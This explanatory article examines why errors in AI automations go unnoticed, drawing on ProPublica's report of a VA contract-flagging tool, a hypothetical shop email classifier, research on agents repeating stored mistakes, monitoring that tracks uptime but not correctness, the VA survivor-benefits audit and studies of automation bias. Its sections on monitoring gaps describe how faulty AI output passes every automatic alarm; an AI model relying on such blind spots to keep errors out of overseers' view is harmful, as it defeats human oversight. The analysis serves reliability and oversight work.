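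The second pass had its own repeated error. Lavingia told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but gave it little idea of what a hospital needs to provide that care. Nearly every justification the model wrote contained some version of the phrase "direct patient care". It flagged contracts for the department's internet service on the grounds that an internet connection is several steps removed from a patient. It also flagged a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model had marked every basic fact about that contract as "not found" and assumed the work was administrative.

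Somebody revised the instruction after seeing earlier results, but the only revisions ProPublica could link to past errors dealt with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Wrongly flagged contracts, like the one for ceiling lifts, led to no such change, so those errors could recur.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It didn't cancel any of them itself, which makes it different from the shop's automation. Lavingia passed the list to department staff and told ProPublica that no contract ended without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he said. He acknowledged the wrong values but said staff later corrected them.

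The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, defended the review as a "commonsense precedent" and said that employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed contracts several times before any decision to cancel or reduce them. In ProPublica's later coverage, he and Lavingia both said that staff had reviewed everything on the list before deciding what to cut.

It is hard to tell how well that review worked. ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research, but the department may have had other reasons for cancelling them. It said it had ended nearly 600 contracts but declined to give details, so outsiders can't tell how many of those decisions the tool influenced. Employees said they sometimes had little time to defend a contract. One recalled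 getting a few hours, and one internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. But those accounts date from before Lavingia's arrival, so they don't show how carefully staff checked his list. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations, ProPublica reported.

The reporters could find the errors because they had the tool's results as well as its code, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025), an account of the investigation from a network of investigative journalists. A number that appears 1,100 times is also easy to notice once somebody sorts the column. The shop's misreadings are harder to spot because a wrong account cancellation looks like a correct one in the list.

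### When the automation stores its own mistake

Many automations save the model's conclusions and use them in later runs. An early misreading can then cause later ones, including on emails the model would otherwise have read correctly.

| Where the shop's misreading ends up | What it does there |
| --- | --- |
| Customer record | The record now says that the customer asked to leave. When they write to ask about their kettle, the model reads their email together with that note. |
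| Sender rule | A rule files all further emails from that address under closed accounts, and the model no longer reads them. |
| Memory of an AI agent | The agent looks up how it handled a similar email last time and does the same again. |
| Examples in the instruction | The automation adds recent emails and their labels as examples, including duplicate orders labelled as account cancellations. |
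| Training data | A new model learns from the old model's labels. |

Records and sender rules are ordinary software, so they apply the error every time until someone changes them. Faraz's email responder marked the chief executive's address as do-not-contact, and improving the instruction afterwards would not by itself have removed that mark. The next error may also differ from the first. If a customer sends an ordinary email asking "Where is my parcel?", a note about a closed account may lead the model to treat it as an old matter.

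### Earlier answers in the same conversation

Some automations put many items through one long conversation, so the model receives its own earlier answers along with each new item. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether earlier mistakes lead to new ones. Each model was given a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. Nearly all the models could do this almost perfectly on the first turn.

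The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly, even if the total it started from was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of earlier errors rose. Larger models did better in long conversations that contained no errors, but earlier errors still made them less accurate. The researchers suggest that this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

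Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did much better. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. For other models, deleting the earlier conversation helped, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

Later research is less reassuring about reasoning models. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them by giving them a difficult problem, a wrong attempt at solving it, and an instruction to check that attempt first. On competition mathematics, most of the freely downloadable models scored around 10 to 20 percentage points lower than when they worked from scratch. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% on one set of problems. The strongest models' scores dropped much less, and a single wrong attempt lowered GPT-5's by at most about six points. Even when the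 prompt stated outright that the attempt was wrong, most scores stayed below those achieved without it, and the new solutions still resembled the wrong one.

The two studies' results probably differ because their models reasoned about different things. Sinha and colleagues found that their reasoning models did not refer back to earlier answers. Cheng and colleagues told theirs to examine the wrong attempt, which made it part of the reasoning. For the shop, then, telling the model "the last label was wrong" may work less well than removing the wrong label from the conversation.

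Even if a model usually solves a problem, it may fail when the earlier conversation contains errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared how often models solved each problem with and without such errors. For GPT-4.1, the two success rates were barely related, so high accuracy without the errors offered little protection. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they were strongly related, with a correlation of 0.73, so the amount of protection depends on the model.

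An earlier answer can influence a model's answer to a different question. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, gave 22 freely downloadable models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong set the first answer to "Yes" or "No" and kept everything else identical. Changing that word shifted the probabilities for the second answer in all 22 models, sometimes towards the first answer and sometimes away from it.

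None of these experiments involved sorting emails, and most used mathematics or general knowledge. Still, the shop can easily avoid this whole group of problems by starting a new conversation for every email.

### An agent that remembers its mistakes

A misreading can carry over into a new conversation if the automation looks up old cases. AI agents, which carry out a task over several steps and choose their own actions, often save each task along with what they did. When a new task arrives, such an agent retrieves the most similar old ones and uses them as examples.

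Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three such agents. One answered questions about patient records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on internet-connected devices. The more a new task resembled a remembered one, the more the agent's output resembled its earlier output, a pattern the researchers call experience-following. This is useful when the earlier output was right, but when it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error. It then saves the result as another example, which makes the error more likely next time.

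The researchers compared four ways of filling the memory. The "fixed" memory held a small set of examples that never grew. In the other three, the agent saved everything, only what another language model approved, or only what matched the known correct answer closely enough.

| What the agent saved | Patient records: correct | Driving: successful | Network attacks: correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
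| Nothing new (fixed memory) | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| What a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| What matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing for two of the agents and made almost no difference for the third. In the driving task, the researchers also replaced the remembered outputs with correct ones and changed nothing else. Performance improved immediately, which indicates that the wrong examples had been hurting it. For the agent that saved everything, the gap between the version with the original outputs and the version with correct ones widened over time.

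Checking each case against the correct answer worked best, but the researchers already had those answers, whereas a company would need people to supply them. These agents mostly ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. However, the researchers also saw experience-following in larger models.

Some agents store general rules as well as individual cases. After a week of duplicate orders, the shop's agent might write itself the note "customers who say 'cancel' want to close their account". Deleting that note may not be enough, because the agent has already closed dozens of accounts under the rule and saved each case. The next time it looks through those cases for lessons, it can derive the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe this problem in *More Memory, Worse Agents* and call it error reproduction.

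In one tested alternative, the agent keeps its records of past tasks but works out new guidance for each task, then discards it. In all four comparisons, this did better than storing the guidance for later. The model Llama-4-Scout completed 54.7% of a set of simulated household tasks when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. In a simulated online shop, the figures were 46.3% and 34.0%. Another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, gained between three and seven percentage points.

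This is good evidence that stored rules can do harm. The evidence that agents relearn an error after it is deleted is weaker, because it is only a statistical association between earlier and later rules. Even so, deleting the guidance doesn't rule this out, because the records of the wrongly closed accounts remain and the agent can still learn the wrong lesson from them.

### The model's own labels as examples and training data

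A company might also try to improve the model step by asking the model to write the category descriptions itself. Wu and Xiao tested something similar. They had DeepSeek V4 Flash explain each special term from its general knowledge, then answer the questions with that explanation provided. Accuracy rose only from 69.9% to 70.8%, because the explanations corrected 86 errors but turned 79 correct answers into wrong ones. With the real definition, accuracy rose to 96.6%. If the model has no information about what "cancel" means in the shop's inbox, its description of the category won't include that meaning either.

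Using past emails as examples has the same weakness if the model labelled them and nobody checked the labels. Many tools choose the examples most similar to the new email. For an email from a customer with two kettles, those would be emails from earlier customers with two kettles, all labelled as account cancellations. The experience-following that Xiong and colleagues found suggests that the model would then be even more likely to choose that label.

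Retraining carries the error over to a new model. Suppose the shop trains a smaller, cheaper model on three months of labelled emails. Of these, 3,600 are labelled as account cancellations, but 900 of those are really about duplicate orders. The new model learns from those 900 examples that such customers want to leave. Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which repeated training on a model's own output made later models less faithful to the original data. Those studies concern generated data in general, not company email labels, so they don't show how quickly the shop's new model would pick up the error.

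Testing the new model may not reveal the problem, because the shop would probably set aside some of the same labelled emails for the test. A model that repeated the old misreading would score 100%, while one that read every email correctly would score 98%, and the shop might reject it as less accurate.

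## Why do the automation's own alarms stay quiet?

Monitoring software collects figures about a system, such as how many requests arrive and how many fail, and alerts somebody when a figure crosses a limit. Those figures show whether the automation is running. When the shop's automation wrongly closes ten accounts in a day, it is still running normally, so the figures look the same as on any other day.

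### What ordinary monitoring measures

Google's guide *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends four basic measurements: how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail, and how close the system is to full capacity. Companies usually also track uptime, the share of time a service is available. When an automation includes an AI model, they can also check the format of the model's answers.

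| Measurement | What would set off an alarm | What happens with the ten misreadings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uptime | The model's server stops answering | It answers every time |
| Completed runs | A step crashes | All 500 runs complete |
| Format | The label is missing or not on the list | "Account cancellation" is on the list |
| Speed | Emails take much longer than usual | A wrong label takes no longer than a right one |
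| Traffic | The number of emails jumps or collapses | The shop still receives 500 |

Google's guide does count a reply with a success code and the wrong content as an error, but it says that only end-to-end tests, which send a request through the whole system and check the result, can detect one. If the shop sent itself a test email every hour asking to close an account, the test would miss this fault because the model would label that email correctly every time. The test email would have to be about a duplicate order, and nobody at the shop knew to write one.

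Faults in the software around a model can also fail to trigger alarms. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes one in a gateway, a program that passes requests from an application to several AI providers. When two processes handled the same conversation at once, each saved its own version of the history, and the second overwrote what the first had added. The model then answered with part of the conversation missing. Every request returned a success code, and speed, error rate and server health looked normal. The researchers noticed only because they happened to be testing how consistent models stay over a long conversation. The catalogue covers only five faults, so it can't show how common such cases are.

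*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes operational monitoring, which checks whether the service runs consistently, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether it still works as intended. The shop has only operational monitoring. Functionality monitoring is much less developed. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, Rao and colleagues concluded that best practices for monitoring AI systems in use are only beginning to emerge. A standard tool is hard to build, partly because a good measure for one use may be useless for another.

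### How an average hides the fault

Suppose the shop did know how accurate the model was. Overall accuracy is the accuracy on each kind of email, weighted by that kind's share of the inbox. That is where the shop's 98% comes from, since duplicate orders make up 2% of its emails:

**0.98 × 100% + 0.02 × 0% = 98%**

Errors on one kind of email can lower overall accuracy by no more than that kind's share of the inbox. If the shop set an alarm for accuracy below 95%, the model could misread every email of one kind without triggering it, as long as there were no more than 25 of them a day and it read the rest correctly. If a kind arrives only once a day, misreading it every time would still leave accuracy at 99.8%.

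Google's guide warns about the same problem with speed. A service that answers requests in a tenth of a second on average may still take five seconds over 1% of them. The guide recommends counting how many requests fall into each range of times. The shop could similarly work out accuracy for each label, and the 75% for account cancellation would worry a manager, but somebody would first have to check a set of labels by hand. The emails that are going wrong, those about duplicate orders, also have no label of their own, so the shop can't calculate the most useful figure, their 0% accuracy, until somebody realises that such emails exist.

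Even a company that builds language models can miss this kind of decline. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three bugs intermittently made its Claude models' answers worse between August and early September 2025. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, 2025). One reason was that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

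Something similar happened with the coding tool Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces some users' complaints to three separate changes. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so users described very different symptoms. These faults show how hard it is to see a problem that affects only some users, though none of them was a misread email.

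The closest published parallel to the shop's fault is in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, by a different Pandey (2026). The paper describes seven kinds of failure in systems that handle around a billion events a day. In one case, the first step of an automation had to identify a client from partial details and picked another client's nearly identical record. The next steps fetched that record's profile and applied risk rules to it. Each step passed its own checks, and the result was coherent but described the wrong client. Overall accuracy didn't change, because the error affected only clients with near-duplicates in the database. Nobody noticed for several days, until odd spikes appeared in later decisions.

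Pandey publishes hardly any figures from these systems. The paper's accuracy figures of 86% to 88% come from a simulation, in which Pandey generated five weeks of artificial outputs, drawn from 20 categories at first and only three by the end, and held accuracy in that range throughout. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites these figures as empirical evidence that accuracy stayed flat while the variety of a system's outputs collapsed. The simulation does show that a measure of variety would detect such a change, but because Pandey assumed the flat accuracy, it provides no evidence about what accuracy does in a real system. Pandey also describes a real recommendation system whose usual scores stayed healthy while its content became repetitive for one to two weeks, which is better evidence, though only anecdotal.

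### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

Adding more checks does not catch every failure that the standard measurements miss. The most detailed test of this is *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of a personal assistant that Wu runs on a single Mac and uses through WhatsApp and Discord. About 40 scheduled jobs collect material, and language models turn some of it into digests and analyses. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks of whether it followed its own rules, but between 9 April and 2 June 2026, 22 failures got through while every automatic indicator looked normal.

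In one of them, an error page became a news story:

1. A nightly job used a language model to look for themes in about 290 notes. One note contained a malformed character, which cut a request short, and the service replied with an error message.
2. The job wrote its error messages to the same place as its results, so it saved "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as if the model had found it in the notes.
3. A second request asked a model to connect the findings. It wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.
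4. The system sent this to Wu as a routine digest. There was no crisis.

Wu breaks nearly every failure down into three parts. The *trigger* sets it off, here the malformed character. The *amplifier* is the design flaw that spreads it, here the mixing of error messages with results. The *concealer* is whatever keeps people from noticing it. Here, nothing seems to have compared the finished digest with its sources.

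The scheme shows which repairs will last. Removing one malformed character achieves little, because there will always be another. The most important repair was a tiny change that sent error messages to a separate channel. Wu reports that whenever a failure came back, the earlier repair had fixed only the trigger.

At the shop, the trigger is the website fault that duplicates orders. The amplifier is a rule that closes an account based on one label, and the concealer is a run history that lists the closure as a success. Fixing the website would stop these ten emails a day, but the automation would close accounts again the next time customers wrote "cancel" for another unusual reason.

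The failures stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days. In the shortest case, the assistant saved a note under a filename that had a special meaning for the software. From then on, it answered every message with a code that the system removed before sending, so Wu received nothing. In the longest case, the operating system blocked backups to an external drive. It also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, and the system recorded their empty results as normal.

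For months, 67 of the checks passed every time because a mismatch in a settings file made them run an empty piece of code. Wu discovered this by deliberately breaking something that a new check was supposed to catch and finding that the check still passed. Any company can test its own alarms the same way.

People reading the system's output found about 70% of the failures. They noticed that a digest looked shallow, for example, or that yesterday's analysis had never arrived. The software tests found almost none, partly because Wu included only silent failures, which ruled out any that a test caught in time.

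Wu also reviewed the first 15 failures and found that the original rule checks would have fully prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15 cases, the checks failed because none of them covered that type of failure. Wu added new checks after each failure, and these would now at least partly block 13 of the 15 (87%) from happening again. Similarly, the shop can write a rule for duplicate orders only once it knows about them.

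The study covers one system with one unusually attentive user, so the 70% may not hold elsewhere. Wu and an AI coding assistant built the system, classified its failures and wrote the study together, and nobody independent checked the classification. The study omits failures that were still silent when it ended, so 60 days may not be the true maximum. Most of the 22 failures were faults between components rather than misread messages. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an automated observer that Wu later built to read the system's output. Of the 24 failures on record by then, 16 had left no text for it to read. For the shop, the findings about checks are probably more relevant than the durations.

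Bajaj's count is broader but rougher, covering 36 incidents from court documents, regulators' files, company reports and the press. In 19 of them (53%), there was no alert, and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. All four infrastructure failures, such as servers running out of memory, were noticed sooner. Incidents that reach a court are unusually serious, and those nobody discovered can't be counted, so 53% is not an estimate of how many AI failures are silent. Bajaj labelled all the incidents. Pandey also labelled 20 of them and agreed every time, but the paper cites Pandey's work, so this may not be an independent check.

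Bajaj also separates failures that no available signal could reveal from those that a suitable measurement could reveal if someone set it up. The shop's fault is the second kind, since account cancellations rise from 30 to 40 a day and a chart of label counts could show the increase. It is less clear whether the increase should trigger an alert. Google's guide advises against alerts that go off merely because "something seems a bit weird", since people who get too many start to ignore them. The team behind Bigtable, Google's large database system, once had so many alerts that it often missed the problems that affected users.

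### Errors that nobody complains about

When alarms fail, companies depend on complaints, and some errors produce far fewer complaints than others. If a shop wrongly closes a customer's account, the customer gets a confirmation email and can object within minutes. If the model files a customer's email under marketing and the automation discards it, the customer gets no reply, just as they would if the email were still waiting in a queue. Some customers will write again after a week, and others will give up and shop elsewhere. A customer who wrote only to warn that a kettle had overheated may not expect an answer, and will never learn that nobody read the warning.

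The difference in speed can be large. Suppose the automation wrongly closes ten accounts a day and wrongly discards ten other emails a day. Let one in five of the first group complain the same day, and only one in 100 of the second group ever follow up. (These rates are invented.)

| | Wrongly closed accounts | Wrongly discarded emails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors per day | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that a day's errors lead to no complaint | 0.8¹⁰ = 11% | 0.99¹⁰ = 90% |
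| Average complaints | 2 a day | 1 every 10 days |
| Errors before the first complaint, on average | 5 | 100 |

The real gap would be wider, because people who are waiting for a reply take a while to follow up.

Some indirect evidence suggests that misreadings go unreported. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) compared failures of AI agents described in research papers with failures that developers had reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss faults. Misinterpreted input accounted for 8.6% of the failures in the papers but 1.0% of those on GitHub. Broken outside tools and services, which tend to produce an error message, accounted for 2.8% in the papers and 26.3% on GitHub. This pattern would be expected if people mostly report the failures they can see. But the researchers searched GitHub for words such as "crash" and "timeout", which favour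 visible failures, and they acknowledge that they can't tell an unreported failure from one that never happened.

A complaint also has to reach somebody who recognises it as part of a pattern. Anthropic received reports of worse answers in early August 2025 but found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It recognised the problem only in late August, after the reports had persisted and grown in number. At the shop, complaints arrive in the same inbox as other messages. "Why did you cancel my account?" contains the same word that misled the model before, so the model may file it under account cancellation, where no representative will read it.

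A shop that judges its automation by complaints will also misjudge which errors matter. In the example above, it would hear about wrongly closed accounts 20 times as often as wrongly discarded emails, although both happen equally often. If somebody changed the instruction so that the model discarded the ten duplicate-order emails each day instead of closing the accounts, complaints about them would fall from two a day to one every ten days. The shop would probably count that as a success, even though ten customers a day would still receive a second kettle they had tried to cancel.

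## Why do human reviewers miss the error?

Many organisations have employees check the results. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 74% of the 86 AI agent systems in one study of systems in use relied mainly on people to evaluate them. A person can read an email and work out what the customer wants, which a count of completed runs can't show. The US Department of Veterans Affairs also had staff reviewing its automated survivor benefits, yet nearly every decision had something wrong with it.

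### The audit of automated survivor benefits

The VA Office of Inspector General examined 80 grants in which high blood pressure (hypertension) had caused or contributed to the veteran's death, and 80 involving other causes. Early tests had suggested that the system made more mistakes on hypertension cases. These made up about 1,000 of the 8,488 grants on file, so a single sample of 160 would have included about 19 of them. The inspectors sampled 80 instead and weighted the results to match the real proportions. After excluding grants outside the audit's scope, they estimated that about 8,100 remained.

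| Problem | Cases in the sample of 160 | Estimate for all 8,100 grants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision doesn't list the evidence as required | 160 | At least 8,000 |
| Decision lacks the long explanation then required | 159 | At least 7,900 |
| Letter leaves out favourable findings | 145 | At least 7,000 |
| Internal summary lists information in the wrong order | 134 | About 6,500 |
| Wrong payment | 9 | At least 190 |

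A favourable finding is a fact the department has accepted in the survivor's favour, for example that the veteran's service caused the death. It binds the department in later reviews of the claim, so a survivor who never hears of it may not know they have this protection.

The inspectors reported the low end of their range, "at least 2%" and "at least $2.7 million", because nine wrong payments are too few for a precise estimate. Their central estimate was 418 wrong payments, about 5% of the total, costing $6.7 million.

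The automation was therefore much better at making decisions than at explaining them, which it did very badly. Most of the affected families were entitled to the money, although the headline of Public Radio East's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) gives a different impression.

One of the wrong payments closely resembles the shop's misreading. A veteran died in 2023 of acute respiratory failure and chronic lung disease, with congestive heart failure and pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs) as contributing causes. None of these conditions had an established link to the veteran's service, but ordinary hypertension, a different condition, did. According to the lawyer Lostritto (2026), in *VA Computer System Paid Out Millions in Improper DIC Benefits*, the system confused pulmonary hypertension with ordinary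 hypertension and granted the claim. It had paid out more than $22,000 by December 2024. Nieberg (2026), in *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims*, obscures the mistake by writing that the veteran died of hypertension, but also quotes the inspectors' point that only a medical opinion could have linked the two conditions.

### A checklist without the right questions

The department's staff reviewed the automation after each system change, when they noticed a trend, and as part of a regular quality programme. During the audited year, the first two kinds of review led to no recommendations for improving the automation. The regular programme used a narrower checklist than the one for decisions made by people.

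For a human decision, reviewers had to check that the summary of evidence was complete and that staff had researched the claim properly. For an automated decision, they checked whether the system had extracted the data correctly, followed its own rules and reached the right result. The checklist didn't cover favourable findings or require a thorough look at the listed evidence, so a careful reviewer could pass a letter that broke the law.

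This explains the letters better than the wrong payments, because reviewers did have to check whether each grant was correct. The inspectors say only that the reviews "did not always detect" the deficiencies. In the hypertension case, a reviewer who compared the veteran's record with the death certificate would have found the word "hypertension" in both, and would have needed some medical knowledge to see the problem.

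At least one person, an analyst, noticed the incomplete evidence lists and reported in April 2020 that automated decisions named only the death certificate as evidence. (Staff told the inspectors that the rollout began in May 2020, but the department's written comments said November 2019.) The office in charge closed the defect report that April. The inspectors concluded that it took no action because it thought the law was satisfied if the letter mentioned the application and the decision mentioned the certificate. More than three years later, the evidence lists were incomplete in all 160 sampled decisions. More attentive reviewers would not have solved this, because the office already knew about the omission and considered it acceptable.

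The department still disputes part of the audit, saying that its automated decisions comply with all legal requirements and that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings. It also questioned how the inspectors had determined that hypertension claims were more prone to error. They replied that they hadn't concluded this and had only taken a larger sample to test an early suspicion. They had explained the method at the start, and the department hadn't objected. Its own quality staff also agreed with the errors they found. But the department's question about how the two groups compared is fair, because the published results don't give separate error rates.

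The department agreed to revise the checklist for automated decisions but said that it would never mirror the one for human decisions, which exists to catch "human variance that does not exist" in an automated system. The department is partly right, because an automation builds its letters in the same way each time, so one thorough check can reveal a fault in thousands of them. That is a good reason to check fewer letters, but not to ask fewer questions about each one. The inspectors replied that the two checklists need not be identical, as long as the one for automated decisions can identify decisions that break the rules.

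Some of the deficiencies also reflect the rules as much as the automation. Employees told the inspectors that human claims processors often left out the long explanation too. After the inspectors presented their early findings in March 2025, the department dropped that requirement for everyone. The inspectors accept that a short explanation is often enough, but the automation can't tell when a case needs a longer one. Beyond survivor benefits, the inspectors also audited automated burial benefits and estimated that 83% of 12,500 claims contained an error, MeriTalk reported.

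### Accepting the machine's answer

A reviewer with the right checklist can still agree with a wrong answer because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. One way to measure this bias is to count how often people give up a correct answer after seeing a wrong suggestion.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate shown to them. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases its wrong advice led them to abandon a correct assessment. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public switched to an incorrect AI recommendation 9.0% of the time in an identification task, compared with 3.9%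 for cadets at the US military academy at West Point.

Other experiments have found much larger effects. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

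Automation bias may be weaker when people do their own jobs. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Several of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias involved experts doing realistic work. The shop's representatives know their products and customers, so they would probably do better than the online workers. But they would also check hundreds of emails a day, and few of these experiments lasted long enough to show how that affects people's attention.

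### Some errors look right

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed that people are much better at spotting some errors than others. In their experiment, 2,784 online workers saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly read from the table. The workers had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had planted several kinds of error:

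| Error in the figure | How often people caught it |
| --- | --- |
| A spelling error, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real number from the table, but for the wrong year or type of emission | 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

Those rules were on the screen the whole time. Participants could find a typing error by comparing two numbers, but to find the third kind of error they had to understand the table and apply a rule to it. They spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones, which suggests that many of the errors did not make them hesitate.

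The shop's misreading could be hard to spot for a similar reason. A representative who sees "please cancel the second one" beside the label "account cancellation" sees that both mention cancelling. To notice the error, they have to ask what the customer wants to cancel, which is an easy question but one that a reviewer with 499 other emails may not ask.

Programmers have the same problem with AI-written code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants received code from an AI agent and some ready-made tests. Some of the code had a defect that made the tests fail, while other code had a silent defect, such as wrong behaviour in an unusual case, and still passed. Participants could also run the code with their own inputs, which could have exposed the silent defects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* summarises a study of this kind, in which 36 participants were confident in their judgment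 but missed silent defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular task.

Reviewers miss errors in ordinary writing too. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, described in PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors did not adequately address them.

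Researchers disagree about whether missing information is especially hard to notice. The review *For the record* suggests it may be, because the reader has to recognise what is absent. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that the doctors in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of the time. Either way, the department's reviewers could easily overlook a missing favourable finding if no question on their checklist prompted them to look for one.

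### When errors are rare

People are also more likely to miss things they seldom see. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and researchers have found it in airport baggage screening and radiology.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the pictures showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common, but they also raised more false alarms. The students were not checking an AI's answers, so the experiment shows the effect of rarity on its own.

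Adding more people did not help in the 10% condition. The researchers combined seven students' answers by majority vote, and the group missed slightly more cancerous cells than the average individual. If each person catches an error with probability p, a majority of three catches it with probability:

**p³ + 3p²(1 − p)**

The first term is the chance that all three people catch the error, and the second is the chance that exactly two do. With p at 48.9%, the total is 48.4%. A majority vote makes a group more reliable only if its members are right more than half the time. The shop could instead hold an email whenever any one of three reviewers objects. If their mistakes were independent, they would catch 87% of the errors, but false alarms would also rise.

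In the shop's inbox, 2% of the labels are wrong, so errors are rarer than in that experiment. Suppose a representative looks at all 500 emails in a day and has a 51.1% chance of missing each wrong label, independently of the others. The chance of missing all ten is 0.511¹⁰, or about 1 in 800. Ordinary lapses of attention would therefore not hide the problem for long if somebody looked at every email.

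If an error survives weeks of full review, the reviewers must be missing it for a shared reason. They may all accept that "cancel" means closing an account, or work from a checklist that doesn't cover the problem, as in the survivor benefits programme. They may also correct individual labels without realising that the errors form a pattern.

### Approval under time pressure

Careful review takes longer than managers may expect. Beck's participants averaged 48 seconds per table once they had some practice. At that speed, one person would need almost seven hours to check the shop's 500 daily emails, which would use most of the time the automation was supposed to save. At ten seconds each, the job would take less than an hour and a half, but the reviewer could do little more than glance at each label.

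In Rosbach's experiment, the experts had limited time for half of the images. Under time pressure, they did not give up correct assessments more often, but they relied more on the AI and made larger errors when its advice misled them. But more time may not be enough to solve the problem. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between time and accuracy, although slower participants did better once the analysis accounted for differences such as age and attitudes to AI.

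Targets and staffing can also put pressure on reviewers. FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns* covers a 2026 congressional hearing where Representative Nikki Budzinski said that the Department of Veterans Affairs had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. She also said that the department punished employees for missing production standards while giving them unreliable tools, and that some felt more like unpaid software testers than examiners. Robert Orifici, a department official, told the hearing that a trained employee decides every disability claim and that AI only supports those employees.

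Scott Hope of the charity Disabled American Veterans supports automation but expects some complacency among the people who oversee it. In Nieberg's article, Hope compares an automation that handles 2,000 claims a day with employees who can manage 100, and argues that the resources for checking will have to grow too.

### What helped, and what did not

Human review can work well. *For the record* cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in medical notes drafted by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Several experiments on making reviewers more effective have had mixed results.

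Practice on a better mix of examples was among the more promising approaches. Epping and colleagues recruited 290 people through an app that pays for labelling medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the pictures they had to label. The app mixed in practice pictures with known answers and told participants whether they had labelled them correctly. In one version, 20% of the practice pictures showed cancerous cells, and in another 50% did. Participants who saw the balanced mix missed fewer cancerous cells among the pictures they had to label, but raised more false alarms. The shop could give its reviewers practice emails, many of them wrongly labelled, so that they don't get used to agreeing.

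Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped when the practice pictures were mostly non-cancerous. Groups of nine people missed about 28% of cancerous cells when they answered yes or no. Other groups gave probabilities, which the researchers adjusted using the pictures with known answers. These groups missed about 9%, with a false alarm rate of around 3%. The researchers had to adjust the answers at group level too, because adjusting only each person's answers made the misses worse.

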